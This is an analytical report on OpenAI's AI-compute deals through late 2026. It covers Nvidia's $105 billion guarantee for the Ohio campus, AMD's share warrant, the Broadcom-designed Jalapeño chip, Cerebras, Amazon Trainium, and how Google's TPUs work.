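SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. OpenAI starts paying only as completed capacity becomes available. Nvidia guarantees part of OpenAI's obligations, up to $105 billion, and in return becomes the campus's exclusive supplier of AI computing systems. Nvidia, OpenAI's main chip supplier, will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, joining SoftBank and OpenAI as a shareholder (Nvidia, 2026).

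News reports gave different sizes for the campus. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) put it at up to roughly 8 GW. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* put it at 10 GW, with Nvidia backing the first 5 GW. Both sizes are correct, because the 8 GW figure covers only the computing equipment and the 10 GW figure covers all the power the campus needs. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes a 10 GW data center in which OpenAI takes 8 "IT-GW", or gigawatts of computing equipment.

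| Reported size | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10 GW | All the power for the finished campus, including cooling and losses |
| 8 GW | Computing equipment on the finished campus |
| 5 GW | All the power for the first part, rounded |
| 4.25 GW | Computing equipment in the first part, which Nvidia guarantees |
| 3.75 or 3.8 GW | Computing equipment in the rest, which Nvidia has an option to guarantee |

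Ten divided by eight is 1.25, within the range of Epoch AI's ratios of site power to equipment power. At that ratio, the first 4.25 GW of equipment needs about 5.3 GW of site power, which explains the 5 GW in some reports.

Pike County (2026) published draft terms in November that allow up to 17 data-center buildings. Eight gigawatts across 17 buildings is 0.47 GW each. Nvidia's guarantee covers nine construction phases totaling 4.25 GW, which is also 0.47 GW each, so a phase is probably one building. Each building would hold more than four times as much computing equipment, measured by power, as one in Abilene.

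OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to be available in 2028, largely from the local utility's existing infrastructure, and expects construction to continue through 2032. It has not said whether the 800 MW counts only equipment. The later buildings need new transmission lines and new power plants, some of them gas-fired. SB Energy and SoftBank have promised to build at least 10 GW of generation and to spend at least $4.2 billion on the regional grid.

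OpenAI listed permits, environmental reviews and financing among the conditions for going ahead. On November 18, Pike County was still seeking public comment before it could reach a definitive agreement with SB Energy. The county's draft would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in exchange for payments that total $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 buildings. The county expected construction to begin in 2026. SB Energy's smaller site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, is already well behind OpenAI's original schedule, which is a reason to be cautious about the 2028 date.

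### Who pays if OpenAI cannot

Nvidia's guarantee is a credit backstop, like the one Google provided for Fluidstack. Lenders know how to value land, buildings and grid connections over decades, as Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out, but they find it much harder to judge OpenAI's ability to pay rent for 20 years. Nvidia has taken on much of that risk, so SB Energy should be able to borrow more, or more cheaply.

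The guarantee covers "land, power and shell", the industry's term for the site, its electricity and the building without computers. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* lists data-center, power and transmission-related costs. The computers, which Huang estimates are worth $150 billion to $200 billion, need separate financing.

Each phase gets its own guarantee, which generally takes effect when OpenAI's lease on that phase begins. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Kress added in November 2026 that Nvidia's support for the project applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If SB Energy ran out of money halfway through a building, the loss would fall mainly on SB Energy and its lenders.

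If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying after the building is finished, Nvidia must pay defined portions of the lease and power bills. Nvidia has also made a commitment on the property's residual value, a type of commitment in which a guarantor promises that an asset will still be worth a certain amount. For example, if the promised value is $10 billion and the owner can recover only $7 billion by selling the building or finding a new tenant, the guarantor pays the missing $3 billion.

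Nvidia says its guaranties for the Ohio campus include portions of the lease payments and take effect if OpenAI defaults. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, therefore draws too sharp a distinction in arguing that Nvidia is backing the value of the data centers and not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia did, however, call the contracts residual value guaranties in a regulatory filing (Universal Asset Owners, 2026).

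Nvidia's payments across all nine phases cannot exceed $105 billion. SB Energy and its lenders bear any loss above that or outside the defined portions. A guarantor that pays can usually claim the money back from the tenant, but a claim on an insolvent company may be worth very little.

The guaranteed amount for each phase shrinks over its 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028, and the last by 2030. Nvidia's exposure will therefore probably peak around 2030, when all nine buildings are in use and OpenAI has paid only a year or two of rent on most of them.

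Huang argued that another cloud company, AI lab or enterprise could take over the site if OpenAI left. Nvidia's systems run most AI software, so a new tenant would not have to adapt its models to unfamiliar chips. This would help if OpenAI failed for reasons of its own, such as losing customers to Anthropic or Google, but much less if demand for AI computing fell everywhere, because Nvidia would then be competing with other landlords to find a tenant for several gigawatts.

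Nvidia could survive paying the full amount, which equals 46% of its shareholders' equity at the end of July and less than two quarters of profit at its autumn 2026 rate. The guarantee is still a new kind of risk for the company. Its similar lease guarantees for other AI cloud companies had a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion, a thirtieth of the Ohio cap.

### Why the guarantee shrank

The first reported figure was $250 billion. *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) described talks in July about a lease guarantee of that size for a build-out costing $500 billion. Three weeks later, Nvidia signed a guarantee for $105 billion.

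Most of the difference comes from covering less of the campus. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that the final agreement backs only the initial 4.25 GW. If the $250 billion was for all 8 GW, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, or $133 billion for 4.25 GW. The further cut to $105 billion means that Nvidia also guaranteed about a fifth less per gigawatt, perhaps by leaving out some of OpenAI's obligations.

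*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) linked the smaller sum to concern about artificial demand for chips. That may have played a part, but Nvidia could still take on the risk it has postponed, because it holds an option to support the other 3.75 GW in stages. At the same rate per gigawatt, this would add $93 billion and bring the total to almost $200 billion.

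Nvidia alone decides whether to use the option, and Huang, who championed the strategy, resigned in November 2026. Kress became interim chief executive and told analysts it was "business as usual at Nvidia" (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The signed guarantees do not depend on who runs the company, but a new chief executive could decide not to use the option. SB Energy would then need another way to reassure lenders about the second part of the campus.

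### What exclusivity is worth

Nvidia has not disclosed any fee for the guarantee. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, "subject to limited exceptions" that Nvidia did not list in its summary of the terms. Nvidia and OpenAI both describe this exclusivity as covering the whole site. Techstrong IT reported that it covers only the first half of the project, but the companies' accounts carry more weight. Neither company has said whether exclusivity would still cover the second half if Nvidia declined to guarantee that half.

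The exchange looks attractive for Nvidia as long as OpenAI stays solvent. At a 75% margin, one generation of systems for the first 4.25 GW would bring Nvidia a gross profit of $113 billion to $150 billion, more than the most it could owe under the guarantees. If OpenAI kept the site up to date, it would replace the systems several times during a 20-year lease. Nvidia would probably have made some of these sales anyway, so it gains only the sales that would otherwise have gone to Google, AMD or another rival.

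OpenAI gets a campus that it might not have been able to finance on its own credit, but gives up the freedom to choose its chips there. It will owe rent on each finished building, so leaving one empty while it bargained with Nvidia over the price of systems would be expensive. Unless one of the exceptions applies, it also cannot put Google's TPUs at the Ohio campus, the largest it has planned, so any TPUs it buys will need space at another site.

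### Twelve gigawatts and $600 billion

In his August text, Huang put OpenAI's total "existing and planned commitments" for Nvidia systems through 2030 at about 12 GW, rising to about 16 GW if Nvidia extends its support to the rest of the Ohio campus. That extension is 3.75 GW, nearly all of the difference, so the 12 GW must already include the first 4.25 GW in Ohio. This leaves almost 8 GW at other sites, such as those of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave.

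Huang said that "at these levels" the opportunity is worth roughly $600 billion of Nvidia computing through 2030. He did not make clear which level he meant. The figure works out to $50 billion per gigawatt if he meant 12 GW, or $37.5 billion if he meant 16 GW.

Huang's estimate for Ohio alone, $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, fits 16 GW better, but the dates fit 12 GW better. OpenAI expects construction in Ohio to continue through 2032, so Nvidia would probably sell some of the systems for the later buildings after 2030. These figures don't support an estimate more precise than about $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

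Both figures are well above Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. Part of the gap may come from newer hardware. Huang expected about 1.5 million GPUs in the first 4.25 GW, or 2.8 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment, compared with about 2 kilowatts in Abilene. At that number of GPUs, the two figures imply $100,000 to $133,000 of Nvidia revenue per GPU, including processors and networking. Huang also had reason to choose a high number, because he was describing a sales opportunity to Nvidia's shareholders.

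The $600 billion combines existing contracts with plans and is not a binding commitment. Huang did not give separate amounts for the two. Cloud companies will also buy many of the chips and recover the cost through rent, so OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft already include part of this spending. Adding $600 billion to those contracts would count that part twice.

Even so, the total matters for the charge of circular financing. OpenAI's planned use of Nvidia systems grew from at least 10 GW in the letter to about 12 GW a year later, while Nvidia's proposed investment fell from $100 billion to a reported $30 billion. That is 5% of $600 billion, whereas under the letter Nvidia would have covered 21% to 28% of each gigawatt's cost. OpenAI's plans evidently did not depend on the original $100 billion. Customers, other investors and lenders will have to supply nearly all of the money,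 and in Ohio the lenders will be relying on Nvidia's guarantee.

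## Chips from AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and Amazon, October 2025 to November 2026

Between October 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI made agreements with four suppliers of accelerators other than Nvidia. AMD sells GPUs that do the same work as Nvidia's. Broadcom is helping OpenAI produce its own chip. Cerebras sells OpenAI the use of machines built around a single enormous chip, and Amazon sells it the use of Trainium chips. AMD and Cerebras also gave OpenAI rights to buy their shares, and Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI.

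### AMD and its warrant

AMD and OpenAI signed their agreement on October 5, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia's letter of intent. It covers up to 6 GW of AMD's Instinct GPUs. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, OpenAI is bound to buy only the first gigawatt, which will use MI450-series chips. That commitment is still firmer than Nvidia's letter, which never became a contract.

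The MI455X, the AMD chip now going into data centers, can do both training and inference. It has 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (AMD, 2025), which helps most in decode, when a model writes its answer. AMD sells the chips in complete racks called Helios. OpenAI noted when it announced the deal that the two companies had already worked together on the earlier MI300X and MI350X.

AMD's main concession was a warrant for up to 160 million of its shares at one cent each. OpenAI receives the right to the shares in portions, called tranches. To turn a tranche into shares, it has to get through these steps:

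1. OpenAI, or another company buying on its behalf, purchases enough AMD GPUs. The first tranche requires delivery of the first gigawatt, and the full 160 million shares require purchases of 6 GW.
2. AMD's share price reaches the target for that tranche. The targets rise to $600 for the last one.
3. OpenAI meets further technical and commercial conditions, which AMD blacked out in its filing along with the full schedule.
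4. OpenAI pays the one cent per share, or gives up a few of the shares in place of cash, by October 5, 2030.

AMD's shares closed at $466.84 on November 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). At that price, 160 million shares are worth $74.7 billion, and OpenAI would pay one cent each for them, or $1.6 million. But it could not collect all of them at that price, because the last tranche requires a share price of $600. If AMD's shares reached $600 and OpenAI met every other condition, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion.

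The companies agreed to treat the warrant, in effect a rebate, as a sales discount for tax purposes. Its size per gigawatt depends on the undisclosed schedule. If AMD spread the shares evenly, OpenAI would earn 26.7 million shares per gigawatt, worth $12.4 billion at the November 2 price. A gigawatt of servers and networks costs $26 billion by Epoch AI's estimate and perhaps $40 billion at Nvidia's prices, so the rebate would be about a third to a half of the cost. The rebate grows with AMD's share price, so AMD probably did not expect to give up so much when it signed.

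The rebate can also lose value quickly. AMD's shares fell about 18% in the two trading days ending November 2, which cut the value of 160 million shares by almost $16 billion. OpenAI would be taking a risk if it counted on selling AMD shares to pay for AMD chips.

AMD had 1.63 billion shares outstanding in late April (AMD, 2026), so issuing 160 million more to OpenAI would give it 8.9% of the enlarged total and dilute the other shareholders' stakes. In February 2026, AMD gave Meta a matching warrant as part of another 6 GW deal. Together the two customers could own about a sixth of AMD (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*).

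AMD began to record the cost of the two warrants in the third quarter of 2026, when it took a charge of $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share. It was starting to ship the MI450 series at the time, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD paid out no cash and left the charge out of its preferred measure of profit, which came to $2.09 a share. The charge equaled almost a third of that profit.

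### What AMD has delivered

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts on November 3 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had all brought their first Helios racks online (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). This fits the schedule in AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), in which OpenAI would start deployment in the fourth quarter and speed it up through 2027.

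Su did not break down the amount by customer, but AMD's revenue limits how large OpenAI's share could have been. AMD's data-center business, which includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips, took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter. AMD expects AI chips to overtake server processors only in the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), so AI chips brought in less than half of that, or under $4.3 billion. AMD (2026) expects tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt from its deal with Meta. Even at $10 billion per gigawatt, AMD cannot have shipped much more than 0.4 GW to all its customers in the third quarter. OpenAI's first gigawatt was therefore far from complete at the end of September, and the first tranche of the warrant had almost certainly not vested.

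To buy 6 GW between late 2026 and the October 2030 deadline, OpenAI would have to average about 1.5 GW a year. That is half of the roughly 3 GW that AMD and its customers plan to deploy in 2027. Meta has its own 6 GW agreement, Anthropic plans to deploy up to 2 GW, and AMD told analysts that demand exceeds supply. OpenAI can catch up later if AMD increases production, but any shares it has not earned by the deadline are canceled.

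### TensorWave's 457 megawatts

On November 16, 2026, TensorWave, a Las Vegas neocloud that uses only AMD's accelerators, announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 MW of MI455X capacity for six years. It will install Helios racks at several unnamed US sites, where OpenAI will be the only tenant. The first capacity should be running in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*.

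The 457 MW very probably counts toward the 6 GW. The contract falls under OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD, and the warrant gives OpenAI credit for chips that approved third parties buy. If so, it would cover 7.6% of the 6 GW, or nearly half of the first, binding gigawatt. Some doubt remains because neither company has said whether AMD has formally approved TensorWave as a purchaser and measures power in the same way.

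This arrangement lets OpenAI earn AMD shares on chips that another company buys. OpenAI pays rent over six years, while TensorWave must fund the hardware upfront. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the low end of what AMD expects from Meta, the chips and racks would cost $4.6 billion. TensorWave raised $350 million in its latest funding round, so it will need large loans, and its lenders will depend on OpenAI's rent much as SB Energy's lenders will in Ohio. AMD's venture arm has invested in TensorWave, which will spend heavily on AMD's chips.

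### Broadcom and the Jalapeño chip

OpenAI announced its program with Broadcom later in October 2025. Most accounts put the plan at 10 GW of custom chips. The first systems were due in 2026 and a wider rollout by 2029, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom To Build Custom Chips For Future AI Models*. OpenAI (2026) was less specific when it presented the first chip, Jalapeño, on June 24, promising deployment "at gigawatt scale" over several generations.

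Reports a month before the announcement gave a separate figure of $10 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of server and network costs, that would buy about 0.4 GW of equipment, so it can hardly be the price of the whole plan. OpenAI gave no price in its June announcement and mentioned no exchange of shares. The money for 10 GW would have to come from OpenAI, or from lenders and companies that buy the chips and rent them to it.

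Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, previously led work on Google's TPU. He had a team of 40 people in September 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025). OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom prepared the design for manufacturing and supplied the networking, while Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Broadcom, OpenAI's main partner on the chip, also helps Google develop TPUs.

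OpenAI took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, when a company sends a finished design to the factory. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the time at about 16 months, counting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Both are short for a first chip. OpenAI used its own AI models to speed up parts of the work, including designing the arithmetic circuits.

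TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, so OpenAI avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on the chip but still relies on Nvidia's manufacturer. AMD also benefits because OpenAI chose AMD's server processors to run alongside the new accelerator.

#### What the chip does well

Jalapeño only does inference. OpenAI designed it to keep data close to where the chip uses it, because processors often sit idle while data moves between memory, cores and other chips. That data includes the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far that the model uses to generate each new token. Some inference chips are better suited to either reading the prompt or writing the answer. OpenAI wanted one chip that could do both, so it would not have to move a request between machines halfway through.

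In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compared the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open-weight models. The test was InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, which measures how much work a system does at different response speeds. These are the results for the largest model, Kimi K2.5:

| Measure | Jalapeño | Nvidia GB300 |
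|---|---|---|
| Rated power of one chip | 700 watts | 1,400 watts |
| Most tokens per second for each kilowatt of chip power | 18,195 | 11,862 |
| Time to complete a request | 1.56 seconds | 5.31 seconds |
| Highest speed for one user, in tokens per second | 694 | 182 |
| Tokens per second for each kilowatt, when each user gets 182 tokens per second | 6,744 | 120 |

The 56-fold advantage for Jalapeño in the last row is an extreme case. At 182 tokens per second, the GB300 is at the limit of its speed and can serve very few users at once, so it produces few tokens per kilowatt. Jalapeño is far from its limit at that speed and can still serve a large batch of users. If an operator lets the GB300 answer more slowly and fill its batches, Jalapeño's advantage falls to about 1.5 times.

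Even the 1.5-fold advantage at peak output depends on measuring by chip power. Multiplying each result by the chip's power rating gives about 12,700 tokens per second for one Jalapeño and about 16,600 for one GB300, so OpenAI would need about 30% more chips for the same work. Each chip also needs a place on a board, a network connection and a share of the cooling. If these took as much power for a Jalapeño as for an Nvidia chip, the advantage at peak output would disappear across the whole data center. That is unlikely, because a cooler chip needs less cooling, and Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in the tests. But OpenAI may well save less on electricity than the chip comparison suggests.

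The speed advantage is harder to dismiss. Shan and colleagues of SemiAnalysis ran the benchmark at OpenAI's laboratory and found Jalapeño faster than every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several leading open models. They noted that first-generation chips are usually not competitive. However, OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell, and Nvidia began shipping its newer Vera Rubin systems before OpenAI had reported any Jalapeño chips at work in a data center.

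#### The end-of-2026 deadline

OpenAI has repeatedly promised to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but as of December 5 it had not announced any deployment. The schedule had probably slipped once already. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip* relayed a report that OpenAI had hoped to introduce the chip in the second quarter of 2026 but now expected the third quarter at the earliest.

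A small installation would be enough to meet the deadline, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Microsoft as one of the companies whose data centers would receive the chips. A large installation looks further off. On December 1, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center* reported negotiations over about 300 MW of the chips. The site is near Austin, Texas, and would be the first large installation of Jalapeño, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

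If the ratios for Nvidia's systems roughly apply, 300 MW would power 175,000 to 250,000 Jalapeño chips. The location, the developer and the planned 1.2 GW all match the Milam County site, which is behind schedule. Nvidia's exclusivity largely rules out SB Energy's larger campus in Ohio.

### Cerebras and the wafer-sized chip

OpenAI turned to Cerebras, a chip company in California, for speed. Cerebras showed in 2025 that OpenAI's open-weight models ran more efficiently on its chips than on GPUs, and the companies began talks that August, according to The American Bazaar. In January 2026 they announced 750 MW of computing, which Cerebras will install in stages through 2028. Cerebras hosts the machines, so OpenAI does not have to find the buildings or the power.

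A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips before cutting them apart. Cerebras leaves it whole and uses it as one chip with 900,000 cores, according to The Decoder. This speeds up decode because memory is spread across the wafer, so hundreds of thousands of cores can each read from nearby memory at the same time. A GPU, by contrast, has to pull all the model's weights through the connections to its memory stacks.

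In the earlier example, a chip that read 5 trillion bytes a second could give one user at most 50 tokens a second. A machine that read 100 trillion would raise the limit to 1,000, and a 2,000-token answer would take two seconds instead of 40. The difference matters most for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before the user sees anything, and for agents, which have to finish each step before starting the next.

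The wafer also avoids many delays between chips, since signals that would otherwise travel through cables stay on the silicon. Its memory capacity is limited, however, because memory built into a processor takes up far more silicon than the same amount in a separate stack. A large model therefore has to be divided among several wafers. This makes Cerebras's approach best for users who will pay for a fast answer, and less attractive for work that can wait.

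#### The contract and its extension

The reported price of OpenAI's deal with Cerebras doubled within three months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put it at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the deal. Cerebras filed in April to go public, and Claw Times reported, based on the filing, that OpenAI would spend more than $20 billion over three years. The initial capacity remained 750 MW, with 250 MW due each year from 2026 to 2028. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 GW through 2030.

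At $20 billion, Cerebras's computing power would cost OpenAI about as much per gigawatt per year as OpenAI appears to pay Oracle, if Cerebras delivered each year's 250 MW in January. OpenAI would then have 0.25 GW for the first year, 0.5 GW for the second and 0.75 GW for the third, a total of 1.5 gigawatt-years at $13 billion each. If the machines arrived evenly through each year, the price would be nearly $18 billion. These figures assume that the $20 billion pays only for service through 2028, which would make Cerebras's speed surprisingly cheap per watt. They don't account for how many users each watt can serve, and GPUs running large batches may serve more.

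Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants for 33.4 million non-voting shares. According to The Machine Herald (2026), OpenAI earns all of them only if it buys 2 GW, which equals the initial 750 MW plus the whole option. The deal also includes a $1 billion loan for data-center construction, which appears to come from OpenAI. If so, OpenAI is financing its supplier, the reverse of Nvidia's arrangements. Cerebras needs the help because its 2025 revenue was only $510 million and the contract averages almost $7 billion a year.

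Neither OpenAI nor Cerebras appears to have published how much of the 250 MW due in 2026 is running. They plan to work more closely and will design future OpenAI models to suit Cerebras's hardware, according to Converge Digest. But OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, may make it less likely to use its option. Fast responses are the main reason to buy from Cerebras, and OpenAI intends Jalapeño to respond almost as quickly as the fastest specialized systems while matching the output of leading accelerators.

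### Amazon's investment and Trainium

Amazon's agreement of February 2026 combines the largest investment of the four with a chip that has already run frontier models on a large scale. The agreement also includes the extra $100 billion of AWS spending and the 2 GW of Trainium capacity. Amazon was to invest $15 billion of its $50 billion first, and OpenAI expected the conditional $35 billion to follow within months.

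Amazon redacted the conditions in its regulatory filings. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, which relays reporting by GeekWire, says one of them may concern artificial general intelligence. Amazon's commitment to invest the $35 billion also ends if the companies' collaboration agreement does, so OpenAI would put that investment at risk by leaving the partnership early.

The charge of circular financing applies more strongly to Amazon's deal than to Nvidia's original plan. Amazon's full $50 billion investment would equal half of the added AWS spending, while Nvidia's installments would have covered at most 28% of the price of its systems. If Amazon pays only the first $15 billion, its investment would equal 15% of the added spending. Amazon receives OpenAI shares in either case, so it is not simply giving a discount.

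OpenAI will use two generations of the chip, Trainium3 and Trainium4. According to Converge Digest, Trainium4 will calculate faster and have more memory, and Amazon plans to start delivering it in 2027. Part of the 2 GW therefore cannot have arrived yet. Amazon and OpenAI do not appear to have disclosed how much Trainium3 capacity OpenAI was using by December 2026.

Amazon presented the agreement as a way to lower the cost of AI, and a rough calculation is consistent with that. If the $100 billion bought 2 GW for all eight years, the price would be about $6 billion per gigawatt per year, less than half of Oracle's. The real price is probably higher, because the capacity will build up gradually. But some of the money may be for other AWS services, which would lower the price of the Trainium capacity.

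### The four as substitutes for Nvidia

Nvidia's GPUs can train a frontier model and run it for users, and cloud companies already operate them in the hundreds of thousands. None of the four alternatives yet offers OpenAI all of this.

| Chip | Planned power for OpenAI | Work | Evidence of use at scale by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | 6 GW, of which 1 GW is binding | Training and inference | First racks running at OpenAI and at least four other companies |
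| Jalapeño | Usually put at 10 GW | Inference only | Laboratory tests |
| Cerebras wafer | 0.75 GW, with an option on 1.25 GW more | Fast inference | A small company's existing business |
| Amazon Trainium | About 2 GW | Training and inference | More than a million chips running Anthropic's models |

Amazon's Trainium has the best record of these chips. By early 2026 Amazon had installed 1.4 million of them, and more than a million Trainium2 chips were running Claude, according to gentic.news' *AWS Commits 2 Gigawatts of Trainium Capacity to OpenAI*. Amazon announced that Anthropic has since arranged to use up to 5 GW of Amazon's capacity to train and run its models. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, has therefore committed much of its training to these chips. But OpenAI doesn't have Anthropic's and Amazon's experience with Trainium, and it still has to adapt its own software.

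AMD's MI455X is the closest to a direct replacement for Nvidia's GPUs, because OpenAI can also buy it or rent it from several companies. Su told analysts that frontier labs were expanding their use of AMD's chips for training as well as inference. She did not name a frontier model trained on Helios, and customers received the racks only in the second half of 2026. A few months with the first racks is hardly enough time to show that thousands of chips can work together for weeks without serious faults, as a training run requires.

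Jalapeño and the Cerebras machines can replace Nvidia GPUs only for serving users. That could still free many GPUs for training, since OpenAI uses a large number of them to answer requests. Jalapeño could free the most if OpenAI deploys close to 10 GW, but it is the least proven of the four in a working data center.

Software is becoming less of an obstacle than when engineers had to rewrite a model's code by hand for each new chip. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to get three unfamiliar open-weight models running well on Jalapeño within two months. AMD told analysts that one Anthropic engineer, working with Claude, got the company's latest model running on MI355X racks in a weekend. OpenAI and AMD both had an interest in choosing flattering examples, and neither example involved training a new model.

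OpenAI wrote in its August results for Jalapeño that it would keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and other partners widely, for both training and inference.

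## How Google's chips came to be for sale, up to October 2026

Google's TPU has a longer record than any of the four alternatives to Nvidia that OpenAI chose between October 2025 and February 2026. As of late 2025, Google had trained every version of its Gemini model entirely on TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. No one has yet shown publicly that AMD's new racks can train a comparable model, and OpenAI did not design its Jalapeño chip for training. For years, though, few large AI companies outside Google used TPUs.

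### A grid of multipliers

Most of the work in an AI model is matrix multiplication, in which a computer multiplies rows of input numbers by a table of weights and adds up the products. An ordinary processor fetches two numbers, multiplies them, stores the result and fetches the next pair. The fetching can take more time and energy than the arithmetic.

A TPU does this work in a grid of small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call the grid a systolic array because data moves through it in regular beats, like blood from a heart. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the chip reads each number once and passes it from unit to unit, which avoids repeated trips to memory.

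A two-by-two grid of units is enough to show the steps. Suppose the top two units hold the weights 2 and 3, the bottom two hold 4 and 5, and the input is the pair 1 and 10.

1. The 1 enters the top row from the left. The first unit multiplies it by 2 and passes the result, 2, down to the unit below.
2. One beat later, the 10 enters the bottom row. The first unit there multiplies it by 4, adds the 2 from above and sends out 42.
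3. The 1 has meanwhile moved right to the unit that holds 3, which passes 3 down. When the 10 reaches the unit that holds 5, that unit adds 50 to the 3 and sends out 53.
4. The next pair of inputs follows one beat behind, so the units stay busy.

Google's grids had 128 units on each side for several generations, until its sixth-generation chip, Trillium, moved to 256. This increased the number of units in a grid from 16,384 to 65,536. Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so the larger grid does four times as much work per cycle. The inputs enter only along the edge, which is only twice as long, so the chip does twice as much work with each number it reads. This helps because reading is often the bottleneck.

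A chip's speed also depends on how many grids it has and how fast its clock runs, so Trillium as a whole was not four times as fast. Patel and colleagues put its peak speed at twice that of TPU v5p, an earlier chip with a similar area of silicon and the same manufacturing process.

Larger grids are also harder to fill. A 100-by-100 table of weights would occupy 61% of the smaller grid but only 15% of the larger one. Large language models use tables thousands of numbers wide, which fill either grid, but small or irregular jobs leave much of it unused. Nvidia's GPUs also have matrix units, but these are smaller and sit beside general-purpose cores that can handle a wider range of work.

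### Linking thousands of chips

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the chips running it have to exchange data constantly. Google wires the 64 Ironwood chips in a rack as a cube with four chips along each edge. Each chip has six direct links, to the chips on its left and right, in front and behind, and above and below. A chip on the outside of the cube has no neighbor on at least one side, so its link there wraps around to the chip on the opposite face. Engineers call this layout a 3D torus.

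Copper cables carry the links inside the cube, and optical fibers carry those that leave it or wrap around. The fibers run through switches with tiny mirrors that steer each beam of light to its destination. As Deutscher explains, sending data over optical links usually means turning the light into electricity and back, and Google saves power by skipping that step. Google can also move the mirrors to join racks from different parts of a building into one block, or to leave out a rack that has failed. The largest Ironwood block joins 144 racks, or 9,216 chips.

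Few customers need a block that large. In late 2025 Google supported blocks of 4 to 2,048 chips. According to Patel and colleagues, adding chips helps less as a block approaches about 8,000, because larger blocks have more failures and interruptions.

Nvidia's recent racks link 72 GPUs through switches, so data can travel between any two GPUs in the rack without passing through another. Beyond the rack, it travels over a slower network. Google's torus connects far more chips, but data may have to pass through many of them on the way. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculated the distance between the farthest chips in a block of 1,024, arranged 8 by 8 by 16. Because the links wrap around, the farthest chip is half the block's length away in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps in total.

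This matters little in ordinary training, where most chips exchange data with their neighbors. It is a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model that may sit on any chip. Google therefore gave its new inference chip, TPU 8i, a different layout called Boardfly, which has more direct links between distant groups of chips and lets data travel between any two chips in at most seven steps.

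### The eighth generation and Nvidia

Gupta and Mugazambi published these specifications when Google announced the eighth generation on April 22, 2026:

| Specification | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training | Inference |
| Peak operations per second, with 4-bit numbers | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 trillion bytes per second | 8.6 trillion bytes per second |
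| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Most chips in one linked group | 9,600 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 are active |

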